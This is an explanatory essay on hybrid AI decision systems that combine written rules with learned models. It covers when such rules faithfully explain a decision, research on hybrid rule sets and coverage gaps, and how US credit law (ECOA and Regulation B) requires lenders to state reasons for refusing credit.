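# Rule layers in hybrid AI systems: when the rules explain a decision and when they hide it

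## How rules and learned models are combined, and what makes an explanation faithful

A hybrid decision system combines written rules with a model learned from data. Banks use such systems to approve or refuse credit, payment companies to stop card fraud, welfare agencies to choose whom to investigate, and software firms to control which requests a chatbot answers. When someone asks why a decision was made, the organisation often points to the rules, because people can read them. Whether the rules account for the decision depends on how the system combines them with the model. In many systems, the model does more than the rules to distinguish one case from another.

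A rule is an explicit condition with a consequence. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of research that uses rules and logic to explain neural networks, gives a toy medical example: if a patient is over 60 and smokes, the risk is high. Anyone with the patient's file can apply this rule by hand and check whether someone else applied it correctly. The rule layer of a hybrid system consists of such rules. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, worked by rules and could display the ones that had led to a diagnosis.

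Engineers build a learned component from past cases with known outcomes. An algorithm adjusts the component's internal numbers until its outputs fit those outcomes. A boosted-tree score, common in lending, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums, and the largest networks have trillions of weights. Printing out every number in a learned component doesn't produce a reason that a person could follow.

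Rules differ from learned models mainly in that a person can read and apply them. Who or what wrote them matters less. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. They predict arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise they predict no arrest. An algorithm found these rules by searching data, but they read like a rule of thumb and could be used in any rule layer. Length also matters, because few people could hold 200 conditions in mind, even if they are all written as rules. Stan and colleagues likewise warn that symbolic form alone does not make something interpretable.

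### Four arrangements

Some rules decide certain cases outright and pass the rest on to a model. A lender might refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy and send everyone else to a scoring model. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, write such a system as a function with two branches:

output(x) = h_s(x) if x lies in Ω, and h_c(x) otherwise

Here h_s is the simple, readable part, h_c is the complex model, and Ω is the set of cases that a gate sends to the readable part. The system's transparency is defined as the share of cases in Ω. The rules fully explain how the system produced its output for a case in Ω, but for any other case they show only that none of them applied.

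A threshold rule, such as "refuse if the score is below 620", applies a cutoff to a learned score. The rule is exact and easy to read, but it applies only at the last step of the decision. It shows that the applicant scored below the cutoff and that the lender set the cutoff at 620 rather than 600, a policy choice that is open to criticism. It does not explain why this applicant scored 590, because the learned component alone determines the score.

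Other rules work on learned labels. In "if the user asks for medical advice, decline to answer", a classifier decides which messages count as medical advice, and the rule treats its label as a fact. The rule supports the conditional claim that if a message has this label, the system declines to answer. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) states that in systems that join neural networks to symbolic rules, an explanation drawn from the rules is faithful to the rule computation but does not by itself explain how the network produced its symbols.

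That gap can conceal a mistake about what the symbols mean. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop at a red light or for a pedestrian. The network may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, since both lead to the same correct decision. The system would still stop whenever it should, with a proper-looking trace of the rules each time. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the labels in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people. Marra and colleagues also describe a network that receives three images of handwritten digits and is required only to make its first two labels add up to the third. It can do this by labelling every image 0.

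*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) discusses what auditors need to know about language-model agents that carry out business processes. The trace of the process rules is "faithful by construction" and shows why a step happened when it did. Auditors also need to know what evidence the agent considered and whether the formal constraints held, and no single technique covers all of this.

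Finally, someone can write rules to describe a model that already exists. For example, an analyst takes an unreadable credit model, fits a short decision tree (a surrogate model) to its outputs, and reports that "the model refuses people with high debts and less than two years in their job". Stan and colleagues classify 79 of the 273 studies in their review under this kind of extraction, which leaves the original model unchanged and returns a readable approximation of its behaviour. The tree plays no part in the decisions, so deleting it would not change the answer any applicant gets. The analyst can claim only that the tree and the model agree on a stated share of a stated set of cases.

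Researchers also build rules into training, in 71 of the 273 studies. A common method replaces the usual training error L with L + λL_sym, where L_sym measures how badly the model's outputs break the rules and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Breaking a rule can reduce L by more than it increases the penalty, so this method encourages compliance but doesn't guarantee it. The trained system may not contain any explicit rules that someone could point to.

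### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, engineers might train a text generator on explanations written by people, then use it to supply reasons for another model's decisions. The training rewards text that resembles a human explanation, whether or not it reflects how the other model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached reasons for the model's real ones. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

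Asking people how good an explanation looks does not measure its faithfulness, because people who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor is an explanation necessarily faithful because it helps users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the highlights that look sensible and reject the others, but the highlights never reflect what the model relied on.

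Fidelity is narrower than either, and applies when the explanation is itself a model that gives outputs, called a surrogate. It is the share of cases in which the surrogate agrees with the model it explains. A surrogate with 90 per cent fidelity gives a different output from that model in one case in ten, and Rudin objects that a reader cannot know whether to trust a given explanation.

Even a surrogate with higher fidelity could give a false explanation, because two models can produce the same outputs by different computations. Rudin's example is recidivism prediction, which estimates whether a released person will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. In the data she has worked with, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate could match a model's predictions fairly well with the rule that a person "is predicted to be arrested because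 they are black", even if the model does not use race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this error with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race, then concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin's objection to that inference does not settle whether COMPAS is fair.

The distinction has held up, but there is still no settled way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies whose results can vary between tasks and models. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that formal criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Jacovi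 and Goldberg had already argued against a yes-or-no standard because an explanation simplifies the model and so will depart from it somewhere. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs. That is the right question for hybrid systems, since the same rule layer can fully explain why one person was refused but explain very little of another person's refusal.

### A worked example, and the decisive component

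A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants. A written rule excludes anyone with a recent bankruptcy, which removes 100. A learned model scores the other 900, and a second written rule excludes anyone who scores below 620. That removes 300 more, and the lender approves the remaining 600.

All 400 refusals follow from a written rule, and the lender could truthfully advertise that, but the two rules differ greatly in what they explain. The bankruptcy rule fully accounts for its 100 refusals. It names a fact that the applicant can dispute, and anyone can see how these people differ from those who went on to be scored. The cutoff rule predicts the other 300 refusals without error, so its fidelity is perfect, but it contains no information about why those 300 people scored below 620 and the 600 whom the lender approved did not. The lender could replace its model with one that gives tenants lower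 scores, or with a random number generator that puts a third of applicants below 620, and "refused because the score was below 620" would still be true of everyone who got that letter. The written rules therefore explain only a quarter of the refusals, and the reasons for the rest have to come from inside the learned component.

In an individual case, we can test whether a component was decisive by asking whether a different output from it would have changed the decision while everything else stayed the same. This test varies a component's output, whereas counterfactual explanations usually vary the input. In Rudin's example, a refused applicant learns that $1,000 less debt would have brought the loan. If an applicant with no bankruptcy is refused with a score of 590 but would be approved with 640, the learned score was decisive. The cutoff rule also passes the test, but only because it is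 the last step, and reversing the last step of any system reverses the result. It is more useful to count the score and its cutoff as one component.

The test has a problem when each of two components would have refused an applicant on its own. Suppose the invented lender also scores the 100 bankrupt applicants, and 70 of them score below 620. The bankruptcy rule was decisive for the other 30. For the 70, neither lifting the rule nor raising the score would change the decision, because the other component would still lead to refusal. Neither component passes the test for these applicants, even though the lender refused them.

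| Bankruptcy rule | Learned score | Outcome | Decisive component |
|---|---|---|---|
| applies | 620 or above | refusal | bankruptcy rule |
| does not apply | below 620 | refusal | learned score |
| applies | below 620 | refusal | neither alone |
| does not apply | 620 or above | approval | each of them |

One approach is to explain the refusal by the order in which the components run. In ordinary operation the bankruptcy rule runs first and the score never runs, so the rule produced the refusal. This describes what happened faithfully for all 100 applicants, but it is poor guidance for the 70 whom the score would also have refused, because they would infer that they can have the loan once the bankruptcy leaves their record. The alternative is to vary both components together, see that the decision changes, and report that each was enough by itself to cause the refusal. This gives the applicant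 more information, but the lender has to score people already refused under the rule, which it has little reason to do unless someone demands it.

Outsiders also can't tell from a system's outputs which part handled a case. Ferry and colleagues illustrate this with four toy hybrids that give identical outputs for every input, although each sends a different region of cases to its readable part. To find out whether a rule or the model decided a case, an auditor needs to see the system's logs or design.

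### The case for models that are readable throughout

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining unreadable models and build interpretable ones instead. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation therefore differs from the model somewhere. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read the model that computes the answer.

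Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data that come as tables of meaningful features. Her three-rule list had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and the team gained far more from being able to read the results and correct the data. The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS instead of producing it with a standard learning algorithm. But she adds that standard machine-learning methods predict recidivism about as well as interpretable ones.

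Finding a good short list of rules takes work. The algorithm behind the three-rule list, CORELS, looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Problems of this type are computationally hard in general, though CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. Rudin also considers a law that would ban deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable methods.

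Ferry and colleagues reply that a designer can combine readable rules with a black box. Readable models can do worse out of the box, but rules can handle the easy cases in a dataset and leave the rest to the black box. In their experiments, these hybrids performed as well as a black box alone, and sometimes better, while using readable rules for some of the decisions. They also argue on theoretical grounds that using a simple model where one suffices limits overfitting, so some intermediate level of transparency gives the tightest bound on error. They warn that the bound is loose and that its exact values should not guide practice.

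This is a good answer on accuracy, but Rudin's argument still applies to people whose cases the rules don't cover. If the rules decide 60 per cent of cases, a model that nobody can interpret still decides the other 40 per cent, which probably include the difficult cases, where a person may most want a reason.

Rudin's position needs two qualifications. First, Jacovi and Goldberg point out that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. Researchers had applied the term to attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each part of its input, before later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. A three-line rule list passes such a test easily because anyone can work through it by hand, but a rule over learned labels does not. Second, some tasks have no readable alternative yet. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin,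 still prefer interpretable models where feasible, but acknowledge that large language models have no known interpretable-by-design form. The argument for full readability is therefore much stronger for a table of loan applications than for a chatbot.

### How often researchers test for faithfulness

Adding rules to a neural network does not reliably produce the explanations people hope for. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, classified 191 studies and found the results for explainability "less evident than imagined". According to a count cited in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, only 28 per cent of neuro-symbolic publications deal with explainability.

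The review by Stan and colleagues covers 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025, 123 of which build symbolic reasoning into the running model. They found that evaluation practices varied and that few studies involved human subjects. Their first recommendation is to report measures of faithfulness and rule satisfaction alongside accuracy, which suggests that researchers do not routinely do so.

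Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness. They used a language model to record what the papers claimed, not to judge whether the tests were sound. Its answers matched their own on 88 per cent of the 25 they checked. Only 11 per cent of the papers formally defined any goal of explanation, which makes it hard to know what many of the tests were measuring.

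Tests with people are rarer still. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) drew on a pool of more than 18,000 papers and put the share at 0.7 per cent, while Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11 per cent of their conference sample. Such studies can show whether explanations convince or help people, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument they cannot establish faithfulness.

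Practice outside the published papers looks no more rigorous. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Eight of them (23.5 per cent) had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44.1 per cent said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

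## Hybrid rule sets: rules that decide some cases outright

Rules can best be said to explain a decision when they settle the case before any learned model runs. The idea in its current form comes from *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019), which proposes replacing a black box with readable rules in cases that don't need the black box. Wang compares this to a hospital where residents and nurses diagnose patients with textbook symptoms and send irregular cases to experienced doctors.

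*Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) sets out the general method. A hybrid rule set consists of positive rules, negative rules and a black box. The system checks the positive rules first and outputs positive if the case satisfies any of them. If not, it checks the negative rules and outputs negative if any of those match. The black box runs only when no rule applies. Transparency, the share of cases that the rules decide, is 0 for a pure black box and 1 for a system made only of rules.

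### How the training works

Training starts from a finished black box and needs only its predictions on past cases, so the owner can keep its workings secret. A standard program lists candidate rules of up to four conditions each and drops those that cover too few cases. The algorithm then looks for the positive and negative rules that minimise

(share of training cases misclassified) + α₁ × (number of conditions) − α₂ × (transparency)

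The first term counts mistakes by both the rules and the black box. With α₂ at 0.1, a gain of ten percentage points in transparency offsets one more percentage point of error. A higher α₁ increases the penalty for each condition, which leads to fewer and shorter rules.

The search begins with no rules at all. Each step makes one of three changes, with about equal probability:

- It removes a rule, which makes the system simpler.
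- It adds a rule, which usually makes the system more transparent.
- It picks a training case that the system got wrong and tries to repair the mistake. If the black box made the mistake, the algorithm adds a rule that gives the right answer. If a positive rule did, the algorithm removes that rule. If a negative rule did, it either removes the rule or adds a positive one that overrides it.

The algorithm keeps any change that improves the total. It also keeps some changes that make the total worse, so that it doesn't get stuck early on a mediocre set of rules. It does this less often as the search goes on.

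Wang and Lin also built a version that uses a short linear score instead of rules. High scores give a positive output, low scores give a negative one, and the black box decides the cases between the two cutoffs.

### How much accuracy transparency costs

Wang and Lin tested the method on census records, a survey of young people's exposure to violence, coupon offers to drivers, and New York police stops. They varied α₁ and α₂ and plotted accuracy against transparency. On the census data, where the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000, accuracy stayed almost flat until the rules decided half the cases, which took one or two rules. On the survey, used to predict delinquency, accuracy rose slightly up to 80 per cent transparency and then dropped quickly. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell steadily as transparency rose.

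Wang had earlier measured what share of cases the rules could decide with no loss of accuracy. It was about 90 per cent for credit card default and 65 to 82 per cent for recidivism, depending on the black box, but only 10 to 26 per cent for predicting which diabetes patients would return to hospital. In an application to medical crowdfunding, a neural network predicted which appeals would fail with 96 per cent accuracy, while a hybrid whose rules decided 82 per cent of the appeals was 77 per cent accurate. This comparison put the rules at a disadvantage, because they could use only facts known at launch, while the network also used the first week's activity.

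The original method gives users little control over transparency. Ferry and colleagues reran it with the same settings and different random seeds, and the resulting transparency varied widely. Their method, HybridCORELS, extends CORELS, an algorithm that finds short rule lists. The user sets a minimum transparency, and the algorithm finds the rule list that scores best on the training data among those that meet the minimum.

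One version of HybridCORELS trains the black box first, as Wang and Lin do, so the rules can correct its known mistakes. The other trains the rules first and then the black box on all the data, with extra weight on the cases the rules don't decide. On census income and employment data, HybridCORELS reached about 70 per cent transparency with no loss of accuracy. Ferry and colleagues' theory also predicts that the best level of transparency rises as the training set grows and is lower for a more complex black box, which needs more of the cases to learn from without overfitting.

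The newest design replaces the rules with a series of small decision trees. In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026), each tree either decides a case or passes it to the next, and a black box decides the remaining cases. On all 25 of the paper's datasets, these hybrids came within two percentage points of XGBoost, a leading boosted-tree method, while sending at most about 40 per cent of cases to the black box. Rudin, who argues for models that are readable throughout, co-wrote the paper.

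On some tasks, a black-box model is barely more accurate than a readable one. Heile and colleagues found that on home-equity credit data from the scoring company FICO, a single readable decision tree was right 70.5 per cent of the time and XGBoost, a black-box model, 71.2 per cent. That gap is smaller than the variation between test runs, so a lender with similar data would have little reason to build a hybrid.

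### What the rule guarantees for a covered case

When a rule covers a case, the rules alone decide it, so replacing the black box with any other model would not change the output. Anyone who checks a negative output by hand must also confirm that no positive rule applied, which is easy when there are only a few positive rules.

Such an explanation is faithful, but that doesn't make the rule a good reason. One rule in Wang's crowdfunding model predicts failure for any appeal launched in June. If a patient's family launches an appeal that month, that rule is enough to produce the prediction. The family would probably find the rule absurd, but they can see what they are objecting to, which they couldn't with a black box.

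The rule also doesn't show what would reverse the decision. In one of Wang and Lin's census models, a negative rule predicts a low income for people with no capital gains or losses, at most 13 years of education, no bachelor's degree and a job outside tech support. Someone who moves into tech support no longer meets this rule. But unless the model's other rule covers them, their case goes to the black box, which may well predict a low income too. Similarly, the black box could still refuse an applicant who no longer meets a refusal rule.

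The rules also don't explain why the boundary between covered and uncovered cases lies where it does. Training sets that boundary by testing candidate rules against past cases and, in most of these methods, against one black box's predictions. Slightly different data can move it. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) trained thousands of hybrids on resampled data and compared those with nearly the same accuracy. When both parts of the system handled a substantial share of cases, many people fell under the rules in some of these hybrids and went to the black box in others. Nothing in the rules themselves justified choosing one of these hybrids over another.

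### When the refusals fall outside the rules

The training objective rewards covering cases, whatever the outcome. If one outcome is easier to predict with a short rule, the rules may cover only that outcome. This happened in Wang's model of the survey on violence. Its positive rule set was empty, and one negative rule decided 78 per cent of cases, always predicting that the young person would not become delinquent. The hybrid was as accurate as the black box alone and 78 per cent transparent, but the black box made every prediction of delinquency.

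The census model mentioned above also has only negative rules. Its two rules decide 71.6 per cent of cases, and every prediction of an income above $50,000 comes from the black box. A hybrid can have rules for both outcomes, as Wang and Lin showed by training another model on the violence survey that reached 80 per cent transparency with one positive rule and one negative rule. The two survey models have about the same transparency, but only the second can give a readable reason for an adverse prediction.

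Simple arithmetic shows how much a transparency figure guarantees. Suppose the rules decide a share T of all cases and the system refuses a share r. The rules must then account for at least

(T + r − 1) / r

of the refusals, or possibly none if this is zero or less. With 90 per cent transparency and a refusal rate of 30 per cent, the rules decide at least two-thirds of the refusals. With 80 per cent transparency and a refusal rate of 20 per cent, they may decide none of them. High transparency therefore guarantees least where refusals are rare, as in fraud screening, and an organisation that reports it should report the figure for refusals separately.

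Coverage can also be uneven between groups of people. Ferry and colleagues give an example of a hybrid model with three rules, trained on the COMPAS recidivism data. Two rules predict no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with few or no prior crimes, and the third predicts reoffending for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior crimes. The rules decide 42.7 per cent of cases, but none covers defendants under 24.

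Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured such gaps as the difference in coverage between the groups with the highest and lowest coverage. In several settings the gap approached 1, so the rules decided nearly every case in one group and almost none in another. With Wang's method on the COMPAS data, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than other groups. The gaps tended to be largest when the rules decided between a quarter and three-quarters of cases.

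Evidence also suggests that the cases the rules don't cover are the hard ones. Heile and colleagues report that the black box's error rate on the cases it receives can be more than ten times the readable part's error rate on the cases it keeps. This is partly by design, since the readable part keeps the easy cases. But they also point to overfitting. A black box can look unusually accurate in some region of the training data by chance, so the hybrid sends that region to it and then does badly on new cases. People whose cases go to the black box get no readable reason, and they may not get a more reliable decision either.

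Designers can partly fix this. Jabbar Zare and colleagues added a limit on the coverage gap to HybridCORELS, which shrank the gaps with little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. But whether a rule or the black box decided a given person's case remained about as arbitrary as before. A designer could also require the rules to cover a minimum share of refusals, though short rules for hard cases might reduce accuracy more.

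### Rules that correct or accompany a classifier

Two designs from 2025 also combine readable rules with a classifier and present the rules as explanations, but the rules have a weaker role. In *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (Wielinga and Heyninck, 2025), the classifier and the rules both process every case. The rules come from FOLD-R++, an algorithm that learns rules with exceptions, such as "the tumour is malignant if its cells are not uniform in size, unless a listed exception applies". The system uses the classifier's prediction if the classifier's confidence is above 0.6, and the rules' prediction otherwise.

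Wielinga and Heyninck tested this on five medical datasets with four kinds of classifier. The largest gains came where the classifier was weak. In autism screening, the rules raised the accuracy of a support vector machine, a standard classifier, from 72.6 to 94.0 per cent, but the rules alone were 93.4 per cent accurate. Adding the rules to a random forest lowered its accuracy from 97.4 to 96.1 per cent.

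The system records a proof tree for every patient, listing which conditions held and which failed. When the classifier's confidence is above the 0.6 threshold, this tree has no effect on the output. For one heart patient, the classifier predicted disease with 0.77 confidence and the rules agreed, so the proof tree looks like a sensible explanation of the output, even though the output would have been the same without any rules. The problem is clearer in a breast cancer case, where the classifier was almost certain that the tumour was malignant but the rules concluded that it was benign. The system correctly reported a malignant tumour, but the recorded proof tree supports the opposite conclusion. Wielinga and Heyninck acknowledge this as a limitation.

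When the classifier's confidence is at or below the threshold, the rules produce the output, but they are only part of the reason for it, because they apply only when confidence is low. Two patients who match each other on every condition in the rules can get opposite results if the classifier is confident about only one of them. In a hybrid rule set, two people who match on every condition and fall under a rule always get the same result.

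People can also misreport a rule that did decide the case. Wielinga and Heyninck describe a heart patient whose result the rules changed from "absent" to "present". They say the patient met the main conditions for "absent" and the exceptions they mention did not hold, but the printed rule would then give "absent". One of six other exceptions may have applied, but they name none. A reader can catch the discrepancy only because the rule is written out.

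The second design is a customer-retention model from Krukrubo, Odede and Olusegun (2025). Their paper, *Augmenting Intelligence*, reports 94 per cent accuracy with four rules that people wrote, covering risks such as late payment and monthly contracts. These add to rules that an algorithm found, which mostly describe customers who stay. Before training, Krukrubo and colleagues use all these rules to give each past customer an explanation code. They then train a support vector machine on the customer data to predict together whether a customer will leave and which code applies.

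The rules therefore never run when the system handles a new customer. The classifier predicts a code the same way it predicts departure, and the system displays the rule that the code stands for. It can name late payment as the reason for a customer who has always paid on time. The 94 per cent is the share of the 2,000 test customers for whom both predictions were right, so the forecast, the stated reason or both were wrong for about 120 of them. The version with eight handwritten rules scored 92.9 per cent, but it had a different set of codes to predict, so the comparison is weak evidence that four rules explain more than eight.

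A correct code means that the classifier picked the same rule the labelling procedure would have. It doesn't show that the classifier forecast the departure because of late payment, since it could have relied on other facts that tend to accompany late payment. Applying the named rule to the customer's record would catch a false reason, but it could not show that a true one influenced the forecast.

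## Credit refusals: which part of the system the law says must be explained

The hypothetical lender refused 300 people because of a learned score, and "your score was below 620" was true of all of them. A US lender can't give that as its reason. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give specific reasons in writing or tell the applicant how to get them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

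The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules under the Act, known as Regulation B. These require a lender to give its principal reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes a passage from the regulation that treats two common answers as insufficient. One is that the refusal was based on the lender's internal standards or policies, which points to the rule layer without naming a rule. The other is that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, which reports the result of a threshold rule.

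US courts have said that this duty is meant to protect consumers and educate them. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reason can improve their finances or correct a mistake in their records. A convincing but false reason would defeat both purposes, because it could hide discrimination and lead the applicant to fix the wrong thing.

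### What the lender must disclose

The official comments on Regulation B, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, come close to requiring a faithful explanation. Comment 2 on paragraph 9(b)(2) says the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. Under comment 4, a lender that refuses credit based on a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. For example, if the reason was "age of automobile", the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what the age of a car has to do with repaying a loan.

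Other comments restrict what a lender can give as an explanation. A lender that has enough information to decide can't give "incomplete application" as the reason, even if some information is missing. It also can't meet its duty to give reasons by disclosing that it used a credit report. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose a credit score they relied on and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Under comment 9, disclosing those factors doesn't satisfy ECOA. They explain the score, which may be only one of the things the lender considered.

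The duty to explain is limited, however. Under comment 3, a lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant who would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt may learn only that debt was a factor. According to the comments, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If dozens of inputs contributed to a low score, an accurate list of four may leave out much of what produced it.

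When a written rule automatically refuses an applicant because of a fact such as a bankruptcy, a bad history with the same lender, or being a minor, comment 8 requires the lender to name that fact. The 100 bankrupt applicants in the example would learn that bankruptcy was the reason. But comment 8 doesn't require the lender to score them too, so the 70 who would also have failed on their score may not learn that.

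### Three applicants in a combined system

Under Comment 7, a lender that combines a credit score with human judgement must draw its reasons for a refusal from the component that the applicant failed. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores below 600. Applicants who score 660 or more pass the scoring stage, but a loan officer can still refuse them because of something in their file. The comment calls the range between 600 and 659 a gray band, where the score does not decide the outcome and the officer makes a full assessment.

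Ana scores 570, and the lender refuses her credit without a review. The reasons it gives her must be factors in the scoring system, such as high card balances or a short credit history.

Ben scores 700, but the officer refuses him because his job ends in two months. The notice must give the officer's reason. Ben passed the scoring stage, so the notice can't cite his card balances if only the scoring system considered them, even if they lowered his score. His job is still the officer's reason even if the scoring system also considered it.

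Cara scores 630, and the officer refuses her after finding that her income is irregular. The reasons given to her must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. The advice about four reasons applies to the combined total.

Under Comment 7, the reasons depend on the applicant's route through the system, so they may come from a component that wasn't decisive. If Ana had scored 640, she would have gone to the officer, who might have refused her too, but the lender doesn't have to find out. If Cara had scored 700, the officer might still have refused her for the same irregular income. Her score may therefore have made no difference, yet she still gets reasons based on it. The advantage is that a lender needs only a record of what happened.

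### Written rules in place of the loan officer

Comment 7 was written with a human reviewer in mind, but many lenders now use written rules instead. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued in April, gives some support for treating the two alike. It includes a comment that classes any credit system as "judgmental" if it doesn't meet the regulation's criteria for a statistically sound scoring system. Rules that a credit committee wrote from experience would probably fail those criteria, so they would count as judgmental and comment 7 would apply to them directly.

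This reading is open to challenge, because the definition has a different purpose, which is to determine which systems may use an applicant's age to predict repayment. Comment 6 also requires the reasons in a judgemental system to relate to what "the person making the decision" reviewed, and an automated rule has no such person.

For most refusals, the lender must explain whichever part of the system led to the refusal. If a rule excludes someone because of one fact, comment 8 requires the lender to name that fact. Comment 4 requires the lender to give factors from the score if the score led to the refusal. It is harder to determine what the lender must explain when a rule uses a model's output.

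Regulation B does not accept failure to reach a qualifying score as an explanation for refusing credit, so a lender cannot give "score below 620" as the reason under comment 7, even though the cutoff is a written rule that the applicant failed. In effect, the regulation treats the score and its cutoff as one component, and the lender has to find its reasons among the factors that make up the score.

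Some rules combine a score with another fact, for example "refuse if the score is below 660 and loan payments would exceed 40 per cent of income". For an applicant with a score of 640 and payments at 45 per cent of income, neither fact alone would have led to refusal. "Payments too high for your income" is true, but this rule would not refuse someone with the same payments and income and a score of 700. Cara's case, the closest comparison, suggests that the lender must give both the payment burden and the factors that lowered the score. Leaving out the score would also seem to conflict with comment 4, which forbids omitting a principal reason.

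Rules that use learned labels fit the comments less well. Suppose a rule refuses anyone whose income the lender can't verify, and a model labels income as verified or not from bank statements. The model fails to recognise the wages of someone with three employers. If the lender gives the reason as "Unable to verify income", it accurately reports the label that the rule used but doesn't disclose the model's mistake. If a loan officer had made the same mistake, the applicant could at least ask which payments the officer had missed. One could argue that the factors "actually considered" were the features of the bank statements, and that the lender should name those. But under comment 3 the lender can leave out how a factor counted against the applicant, and none of the comments covers a component that turns documents into facts.

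The law requires less explanation than Wang and Lin's hybrid rule sets could provide. A lender could probably satisfy the comments by listing the factors in the rule that applied, such as "income" and "length of employment", without the values that triggered it. Printing the whole rule would take one line and show the applicant which condition to dispute.

A surrogate model is a risky source of reasons because it may use a factor that the credit model never scored. Comment 4 forbids the lender to give such a factor as a reason for refusal. According to a note to Circular 2022-03, explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

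### The US position now

The CFPB has since withdrawn the guidance that applied the duty most directly to machine learning. In Circular 2022-03, it concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) concluded that lenders can't rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms when the listed reasons are not the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

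The CFPB withdrew 67 documents that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for consumers (NCLC, 2025). The CFPB objected to guidance that adds to the burden on industry and planned to reduce enforcement, but it didn't criticise the reasoning in any particular document.

Withdrawing the circulars left the statute, Regulation B and the official comments in force. The NCLC has an interest in stressing this, but the circulars support the point because they relied on those texts. For instance, an official comment on the sample forms already says that a lender can't tick the closest reason listed if it wasn't the one actually used.

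The CFPB itself inferred that a lender may not use a model it can't explain. The inference seems sound, because the duty to give reasons has no exception for complex technology. But a lender that wants to dispute it no longer has a current agency circular against it. The CFPB also said it did not intend to prioritise enforcing withdrawn guidance.

In April 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. The test dated from the 1970s and allowed people to challenge a lending practice that looked neutral but disadvantaged a protected group more than others without a legitimate justification. Under the new comments, ECOA prohibits neutral criteria only if they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them to favour or harm people on that basis.

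This change didn't alter the duty to give reasons, but it limits what applicants can do with an accurate reason. For example, if a model gives tenants lower scores, a refused applicant might learn that "type of housing" was a principal reason. Previously, she could have argued that this factor disproportionately harmed black applicants and had no good business justification. Under the amended regulation, she would have to show intent, which is difficult if an algorithm selected the factor from past data. For home loans, she might still have a claim under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court has held that it covers discriminatory effects.

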